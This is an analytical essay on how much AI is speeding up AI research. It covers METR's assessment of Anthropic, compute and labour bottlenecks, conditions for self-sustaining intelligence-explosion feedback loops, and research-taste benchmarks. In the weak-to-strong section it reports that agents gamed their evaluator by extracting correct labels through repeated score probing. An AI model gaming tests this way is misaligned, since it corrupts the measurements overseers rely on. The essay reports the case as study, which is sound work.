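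The test sample is also small, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. One possible distortion comes from a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces, which began with GPT-4o in 2024. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so if OpenAI didn't correct for the change, the graph may understate the earlier improvement and exaggerate the contrast with 2026.

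Most puzzlingly, the break doesn't appear in OpenAI's scores on broader capability indices. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use additional output. If so, an older model that benefits greatly from a long chain of reasoning could score as well as the trend predicts despite weaker pretraining. Whether or not this hypothesis is right, the loss record is weak evidence for a large acceleration in what OpenAI's models can do.

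Anthropic later published its own loss curve, on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This curve also shows loss falling over time, and Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, stresses that it too leaves out reinforcement learning.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR, an outside team that could examine several kinds of Anthropic's internal data together. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the change is due to AI. Anthropic invited the investigation while preparing to sell shares to the public, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

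METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people over the eleven weeks. The METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for the work without charge.

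METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence on how much AI has sped up AI research comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for noise in the data but not for uncertainty about which method to use. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

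When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including models Anthropic had not released raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks that someone who saw only the public models could still have explained the data as a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, with no other change in pace. The internal models make that hard to believe, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration could still explain the data. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fitted the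 data quite well.

The result is more convincing because people had not expected it. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, so at least METR was not looking for this answer.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast as before. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

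AI's contribution is uncertain because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done in 2026 with the same people, chips and ideas but no AI. METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that training compute had started to grow faster, but concluded that causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The code figures support that conclusion. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's staff merged only 2.5 times as much code per person as they had before AI. Kwa's simple formula converts this to a labour uplift of 1.6, which Greenblatt's rule of thumb converts to research about 1.3 times as fast. AI's help at that time was therefore probably too small to double the company's pace.

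In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread from 2024, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's capability scores may have risen faster in late 2025 because the company was getting a benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's scores didn't accelerate in 2024, but they followed much the same pattern in late 2025, with one sudden doubling and then steady progress.

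This is a good objection because it shows that a lab can double its pace without AI doing much of the research, and it explains why two separate doublings didn't speed up the whole industry fourfold. It would also mean that Anthropic's doubling, like OpenAI's, need not lead to another. But METR saw the company's reinforcement learning data, interviewed people who did the training, and still attributed most of the *current* acceleration to AI. Both views may be partly right if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI's growing contribution has since helped sustain it.

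Readers can't settle the matter because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The missing material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this material because the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since competitors would value an accurate account of what makes training more efficient.

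The redactions could make the public case look stronger or weaker than the full one. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a better argument than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it. An estimate of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because it could show whether Anthropic had found better training methods or had mainly put more effort into reinforcement learning.

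Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR itself would like. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

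In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

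### What counts as a well-specified task

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually a clear way to tell whether the AI has reached it. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on one such task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these results should not be read as a speed-up in real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

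AI agents' scores on such tasks can greatly overstate how useful their work is. In March 2026 METR examined fixes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which a fix succeeds if it passes the project's automated tests. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. If that proportion stayed constant as models improved, a benchmark could still measure the rate of progress correctly while overstating how useful the agents' work is. But if labs are improving models' ability to pass tests faster than their other abilities, it overstates the rate as well.

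Models are also approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. Once they answer nearly every question correctly, further progress barely changes their scores, which could hide some acceleration. METR lists this as a weakness of its estimate, along with the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, making its later progress look fast by comparison.

METR found from the interviews that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely by itself, to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at the company described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. For now, the roughly twofold speedup seems to come from AI doing much of the work under human direction.

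### Comparing the estimates

The code figures and the benchmark scores offer a rough check on each other, since neither is calculated from the other. Applying Kwa's simple formula and Greenblatt's rule of thumb to Anthropic's code output gives these results:

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to the period before AI | Labour uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6 | 1.3 |
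| Early 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 8× | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The last row is very close to the 1.8 we get from METR's doubling and its guess about AI's share. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it is luck. Correcting for the padding in AI-written code would lower every row, and counting AI's help with other kinds of work would raise them. The table also assumes that a faster pace of research brings an equal gain in benchmark scores. Both sets of data come from the same company.

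Together with METR's survey, these figures make it likely that AI had at least doubled the useful output of Anthropic's researchers by the middle of 2026. A fourfold uplift is possible but has little support beyond the staff's own estimates. The effect on the pace of progress is less certain. If METR's lowest analysis is right and AI's share is 80%, AI has made Anthropic only about 8% faster. If the highest analysis is right instead, AI has made the company 2.5 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times fits most of the evidence.

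That estimate may not apply to other labs. OpenAI's pretraining has plainly accelerated, but the backlog of human research explains much of the same data, and OpenAI's broader capability scores have stayed on trend. Anthropic may be unusual, either because its staff have handed more of their work to AI or because it was slower to benefit from reinforcement learning.

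## Whether scarce compute and human work limit the speed-up

Anthropic may already be making progress twice as fast, but better agents won't necessarily double its pace again. People still do part of the research, and testing each promising idea requires chips. As agents do the rest of the work faster, a lab's progress depends more on human work and compute, which are both scarce.

Suppose routine work takes up 60% of a lab's research time and agents make it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 40 days of human work and 6 days of routine work:

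speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06) ≈ 2.2

Even if the agents needed no time, the 40 days would remain, so by Amdahl's law the speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5.

The ceiling on the speed-up rises if agents can do a larger share of the work, to 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Thomas Kwa's simplified forecasting model for METR applies Amdahl's law to all of AI R&D. Kwa guesses that AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026, which would make labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. In the model, the share rises slowly with effective compute, which has to grow by a factor of between 4.5 and 67 to raise the share from 50% to 73%. Effective compute grows so fast that the share still passes 99% in 2032 in the median simulation.

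According to figures Anthropic has published, the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). That is a very fast rise, but even if this 26% took no time at all, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of AI's help must still come from speeding up work that people take part in.

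Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of routine and human work. Researchers can change the mix. Someone who would have spent a week working out which of five training methods was most promising can now have agents build all five. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this by treating research as a large set of tasks that can partly replace one another. With unlimited computing power to run agents on, the most that research could speed up is

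ceiling = (1 ÷ human-only share)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0, no replacement is possible and a human-only share of 40% gives Amdahl's 2.5. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the same share gives a ceiling of about 10. That value comes from an economic model of automation, and nobody has measured it inside an AI lab.

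The human-only share should also shrink as agents improve. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of this horizon lets agents take over about 60% of the research they couldn't do before. The 40% in the example would fall to 16% after one doubling and to about 6.5% after two, raising Amdahl's ceiling from 2.5 to 6 and then to 15. The horizon had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023, so two doublings could happen within nine months.

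But the estimate assumes that research tasks are hard for AI because they are long. An agent might finish a week's coding but choose badly between two experiments, a choice an experienced researcher makes in ten minutes. If many short tasks are hard for AI, the share of tasks that only humans can do could stop shrinking well above zero. Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold research back. The evidence they do have is theoretical. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The model shows why it matters to measure how fast automation is spreading, but not whether it is spreading fast enough.

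### Can thinking replace experiments?

The researcher who has agents build all five training methods saves a week of thought but uses five times as much computing power. Agents could also reduce the computing power a lab needs, by designing experiments so carefully that it runs fewer of them. How tightly compute limits research depends on how much computing power such careful design can save.

Economists describe this with the same elasticity of substitution, here the percentage by which a cost-conscious firm changes its ratio of labour to experiment compute when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab with a fixed number of chips can always get more done by adding labour. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour eventually achieves almost nothing without more chips. The table shows how much research output would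 rise if labour grew and experiment compute stayed the same, assuming the two start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

The AI Futures Model's median setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87, so it treats the two as mild complements.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the compute and staff that labs paid for. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computation used for training. They then examined how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as chip rental prices fell relative to wages.

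One version of the calculation gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The other gave −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If the elasticity is 0, more labour is useless without more experiments.

The two versions differ in what they count as the second input. The first uses raw computation, while the second uses the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. If wages double while the price of computation falls tenfold and the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, computation becomes much cheaper relative to staff, but one full-scale experiment costs a hundred times as much. The labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, this means they bought more of an input that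 had become cheaper, as firms do when it can replace a more expensive one, whereas in the second they spent more on an input that had become much more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute at every lab. A different constant ratio wouldn't matter, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of full-scale experiments a lab could run never changed. The staff figures also include people who did no research.

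The first version uses better data, but adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation reversed its result. That addition should have made little difference if raw computation were the right thing to count. Model size therefore probably matters, even if −0.10 is a poor estimate of how much.

Experience in the labs is also mixed. Researchers already use small models to predict how much larger ones will behave, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. But some methods, such as the transformer, give large gains when training compute is high and rather small ones when it is low, so a lab that tested such a method only on small models might reject it.

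Labs may also have found so many methods that need scale because they kept getting more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that a lab with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that work in small training runs, as academics already do. A chip shortage could greatly slow the search for general agents if they come from very large language models, but would barely slow the search if they come from a paradigm that takes as little compute to test as the one Byrnes expects.

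Agents themselves also need chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers if an expert-level system took no more compute to run than today's models. But running that many would take almost all of OpenAI's compute, leaving very little for each one's experiments. Agents are already using compute that could go to experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Its managers evidently thought the agents' work was worth more than some of the experiments they could have run instead. The share may still be small, though, if it started out tiny.

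Giving agents ten times as much computing power yields less than ten times as much useful labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test from July 2026 in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing per attempt. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The result comes from one agent's run on one task, and newer models may keep improving for longer before they stall.

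### Working back from a doubling

If compute and human work hold research back this much, then a lab whose progress has doubled must be getting a great deal of help from AI. Cotra tried to work out how much, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The inference has four steps, each with an assumption of its own:

1. **AI caused the doubling.** METR thinks AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, but not necessarily all of it.
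2. **Only algorithmic progress sped up.** Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to supply all the additional growth in effective compute. If compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress must have tripled. If algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, it must have become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.
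3. **Labour and experiment compute matter equally, with an elasticity of 1.** AI adds labour but no chips. Research output then rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes a labour uplift of 4 to 9.
4. **Ideas get harder to find.** A lab that moves faster uses up the easy improvements sooner, and needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. This brings the estimate to about 10.

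The size of the fourth step is plausible. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year but has risen 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. Efficiency is now about 2.3 times as high as it would have been. With the AI Futures Model's setting for how quickly ideas get harder to find, the lab needs about 30% more research effort to maintain that pace. If labour is half of that effort and compute is fixed, labour has to rise by about 70%, which takes the uplift from just over 6 to about 10.

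An uplift of 10 would mean doing ten days' work each day, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from their newest internal models. That is close to the estimate, but such reports have tended to be too high.

The estimate is very sensitive to the first step. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. If compute and algorithms previously contributed equally, an acceleration of 1.3 would require algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast, which would require an uplift of about 2.6. An acceleration of 3 would require an uplift of 25. Including the fourth step would raise both uplift figures.

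The equal weights in the third step matter just as much. Kwa's model for METR gives labour between 12% and 35% of the weight and compute the rest. Making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes an uplift of 14 if labour's weight is 35%, and about 100 if it is 20%, which is far more than anyone at Anthropic has reported. If labour has that little weight, AI can't have doubled the company's progress just by adding labour.

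Cotra's argument also weakens the agreement between Anthropic's code output and METR's doubling. The code figures suggested an uplift of about 2.8 by spring 2026. With equal weights, that makes algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast. But if half of all progress comes from growth in training compute, which AI hasn't sped up, overall progress is only about a third faster.

Several things could explain the gap. METR's investigation ran until late October, and by then Anthropic had better models. AI also helps with planning and interpreting results, which the code figures leave out, and it can improve a model more directly by making practice environments or filtering data. The doubling may also be an overestimate. Anthropic needs an uplift of 10 if METR's central estimate is correct, AI is fully responsible for it, and the equal weights are right. The case for all three together is not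 strong.

### When acceleration feeds itself

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For it to compound without more people or chips, each improvement in AI has to produce enough extra research to find the next improvement, which will be harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues worked out a condition for this in September 2026.

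Suppose a lab makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Tripling training compute has typically added about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the calculation assumes that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. The more capable AI then gets more research done. If each point raises the lab's total research effort by about 15%, seven points, compounded, raise it almost threefold.

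In the past, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year while research effort, including staff and experiment compute, also roughly tripled. So each time efficiency tripled, a lab needed about three times the effort to keep improving at the same rate. If AI supplies more than that increase, progress accelerates on its own, but if it supplies less, progress slows unless people make up the difference.

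The general condition multiplies three elasticities, each the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%:

return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it is 1 when both triple every year. The last term is about 6.5, because the calculation treats each point on the index as a fixed proportional gain in capability. The middle term therefore has to be at least about 0.15 for the product of the three terms to reach about 1.

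Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the middle term has been about 0.09. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still hard to distinguish from zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from AI. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. After a threefold improvement in its algorithms, a lab would get a little under twice as much research effort, but it would need three times as much.

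The middle term is by far the weakest of the three. It rests on a poll whose result was probably too high, and it treats an uplift in labour as an equal uplift in total research effort. If labour makes up only half of that effort, a fourfold uplift in labour doubles it, and the product falls from 0.6 to about 0.3. The poll was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The estimate may be too low, because it averages over a period in which AI went from nearly useless to very useful, and the latest points may have been worth more than the first. We can check this roughly against the newer staff reports, in which the reported uplift tripled again, from fourfold to twelvefold, in about seven months. Claude had been gaining roughly a point a month. If the tripling took seven points, each point added about 17% to the value of the staff's labour, which is right at the threshold.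 But METR found that progress had sped up, which would mean more points and a smaller gain from each. Counting labour as half of research effort would put the result well below the threshold again. So the newer evidence probably raises the middle term, but it doesn't show that the term has reached 0.15.

A different estimate of the return to research could change the answer by itself. The figure of 1 relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. A 2026 estimate from Epoch AI, which covers every stage of training, is that it grows tenfold a year. Using that number doubles the return and raises the product from 0.6 to about 1.2, above the threshold. But labs have begun to use far more computing power for coding agents, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimated return.

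How much capability improves with algorithmic efficiency is the best measured of the three terms, because Epoch AI has data on many models of different sizes. But the estimate assumes that better algorithms help as much as more chips do. If many improvements help only when training runs also grow, the estimate is too high for a lab with a fixed supply of chips.

Six weeks after this calibration, Tadepalli split the condition into two: agents must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, and each chip must yield more and more agent work. If only the share of tasks grows, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more of them, while the remaining human tasks set the pace if only the work per chip grows. Both returns have to exceed 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for the work per chip. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied the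 inputs across the published evidence, although he says this isn't the probability that self-sustaining acceleration will happen.

In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, agent work per chip had the lower return, so human-only tasks were the less serious limit on self-sustaining acceleration. The growth rate of agent work per chip also accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. But Tadepalli counts only the chips that run agents. A shortage of chips for experiments and training would make self-sustaining acceleration less likely than his simulations suggest.

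Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* also gives about even odds that better software alone could sustain the acceleration. It gives higher odds to the slower feedback loops that would relieve the chip shortage, about 65% for AI that improves chip technology and 80% for AI that helps produce more chips.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast AI software could improve after full automation. Historical estimates of the return to research labour in three areas of AI have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Using averages from those estimates, they find that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

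This calculation leaves out limits on compute, and including them can reverse the result. If experiment compute is fixed and counts for as much as labour, as in Cotra's third step, then with the same historical averages each doubling would take about 24% longer than the one before. Chan and colleagues themselves call the evidence on compute mixed, and note that the historical estimates may be too high because the number of chips was growing throughout the period. They think newer AI systems are probably approaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but agree that the labs haven't reached it.

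Even a good measurement of the loop today would not show how far it will go. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that whether growth becomes explosive depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, and a weak stretch can be followed by a stronger one. A product above 1 this year would be evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 would be evidence against it, but neither would be conclusive without strong assumptions about how the loop behaves later.

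### Faster without an explosion

A loop that can't sustain itself can still bring general agents much sooner. Suppose the product is 0.6, and new staff and chips improve algorithms by 1%. The better AI then adds enough research for another 0.6%, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5%. As long as the lab keeps adding staff and chips at its old rate, algorithmic progress rises to 2.5 times its old pace and stays there.

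If algorithms and training compute previously contributed equally to progress, overall progress would be 1.75 times as fast. General agents that were eight years away at the old pace would then arrive in about four and a half years, provided they depend on this kind of progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast is therefore compatible with a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself.

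Ord argues that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of progress every year, with many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. He also thinks an explosion is likely to settle into a constant fast pace, because a lab can only shorten each cycle of AI improvement so far. It takes time to train a model and find out what it can do, and the largest training runs can last three months or more. Progress could accelerate dramatically while automation shortened these delays, then continue at a constant pace once they couldn't get any shorter.

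A loop below the threshold does depend on what people put into it. In the example, if the growth of staff and chips halved, the growth of algorithmic efficiency would eventually halve too. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also say AI spending may outgrow what the economy can pay for.

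## Whether AI can take over the judgment in research

A lab that can't get more chips can still progress faster by running better experiments on the chips it has. Choosing those experiments takes research taste, which affects the pace of progress more than coding skill does in the AI Futures Model. If AI systems never get beyond routine research work, the few people at each lab who decide what to try will limit how fast the lab can progress. That limit will loosen too if the systems acquire taste as they improve.

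*TastyBench*, a proposal for testing research taste in language models, distinguishes strategic taste from tactical taste. Strategic taste means choosing a good problem, or noticing that an odd result deserves a closer look. Tactical taste means designing an experiment that can tell two explanations apart, then interpreting the result correctly. A system with only tactical taste could greatly speed up a lab's work on problems its staff had chosen.

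### Searching against a score

AI needs the least judgment when a computer can score every attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, relies on such scoring. An engineer supplies a program to improve and code that measures how good it is. Language models propose changes, the scoring code rates each new version, and AlphaEvolve gives the best versions back to the models to build on.

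AlphaEvolve made one of the kernels used to train Gemini, Google's language model, 23% faster. A kernel is a short piece of code that tells a chip how to carry out an operation such as matrix multiplication. The speedup cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so this kernel can have taken up only about a twentieth of the total. AlphaEvolve also sped up another common kernel by up to 32.5%. Since AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini models, this was an early case of language models speeding up the training of their successors, though only slightly.

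In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which applies a similar method to training a small language model. An agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the predictions improve, the agent keeps the change. Karpathy left it running for about two days, and it ran about 700 experiments and kept 20 changes. When he applied the changes to a larger model, training took 11% less time.

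Most of what the agent found resembles the results of hyperparameter search, as critics often point out. Hyperparameters are settings that an engineer chooses before training, such as how large a step the network takes at each correction, and software has tuned them automatically for years. But an agent that can rewrite any line of the code isn't limited to a list of settings drawn up in advance. One of its changes fixed an oversight of Karpathy's, a missing multiplier that had made the model spread its attention over too many words.

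The gains also carried over to a larger model, which was not guaranteed. Still, people chose what AlphaEvolve and autoresearch should improve and how to measure it. A five-minute test also rules out any idea that helps only in longer training.

### A problem with a set goal

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 project in which researchers at Anthropic gave agents more freedom. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on an open problem in AI safety: how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, which people may one day have to do. To study this on a small scale, researchers have a weak model label some examples, often wrongly, and train a stronger model on those labels. They want the stronger model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

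The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the student would get 80% if it trained on correct labels. A student that gets 65% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered a quarter of the gap.

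The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each agent could form its own hypotheses, write code, train models and read what the others had found. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000, or $22 an hour.

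Some of the successful methods were simple. One first trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a slower rate. This recovered 0.68 of the gap. A person could easily have thought of it, so part of the agents' advantage probably came from trying many plausible ideas.

The comparison with people favors the agents. The researchers were tuning older methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked far more hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on, but none of them predicted the tricks the agents found.

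Whether the methods worked elsewhere therefore matters more. Wen and colleagues tested two of them on new datasets, allowing the settings to change but not the methods. The best one worked on both mathematics and computer code. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse there. The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production system, using a method that had earlier scored 0.78. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too crude, and that a better version might have worked.

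The agents also depended on people for variety. In the main experiment, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own predictions, and made slower progress. In another variant, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This variant did much worse because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. The agents did well when they could run a small test, see what went wrong and change course.

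### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is designed to measure that ability to change course, which is part of research taste. In most tests of AI research, a model can score well by writing good code even if its experiments are poor. TasteVal divides the work between two agents. The model under test plays the Researcher, which describes experiments and interprets the results. Claude Opus 4.8 always plays the Coder, which implements and runs the experiments. Human experts also played the Researcher with the same Coder, and Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell the Coder whether it was working for a person or a model.

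The eight open-ended tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote them from scratch and keep them secret so that no model can have seen the answers. Each attempt may use one data-centre chip for 40 hours and run one experiment at a time. The score measures how well the final result works, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the experiments.

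The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field before starting. At least two attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best attempt for comparison. They then calculated

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed ÷ chip-hours the model needed

for reaching the same score. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

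Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest figure, at 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the best expert, but perhaps only slightly. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. The comparison favours people in one respect, by setting the best human attempt against the average of the model's six. Each Opus 5.5 attempt also cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. But the experts could not use AI to think through their experiments, as most researchers now would, and working through a Coder may have hampered people who usually learn by handling the code themselves.

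On these tasks, thinking could replace experiments, since better choices saved more than half of the computing time. A lab whose experiments resembled TasteVal's could gain as much by letting Opus 5.5 choose its experiments as by more than doubling its number of chips, even if its own staff were as good as the best experts.

The trend is harder to interpret. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

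Diminishing returns may explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert has 95% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model whose results are always about 5% better will reach the expert's final score in 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2. Early in the run, when scores rise steeply, the same 5% would save hardly any time. As models approach the experts' level, small improvements in their results can therefore produce large savings in compute. Those savings are valuable to a lab that is short of chips, but they don't show that models' progress in finding solutions beyond the experts' reach is accelerating.

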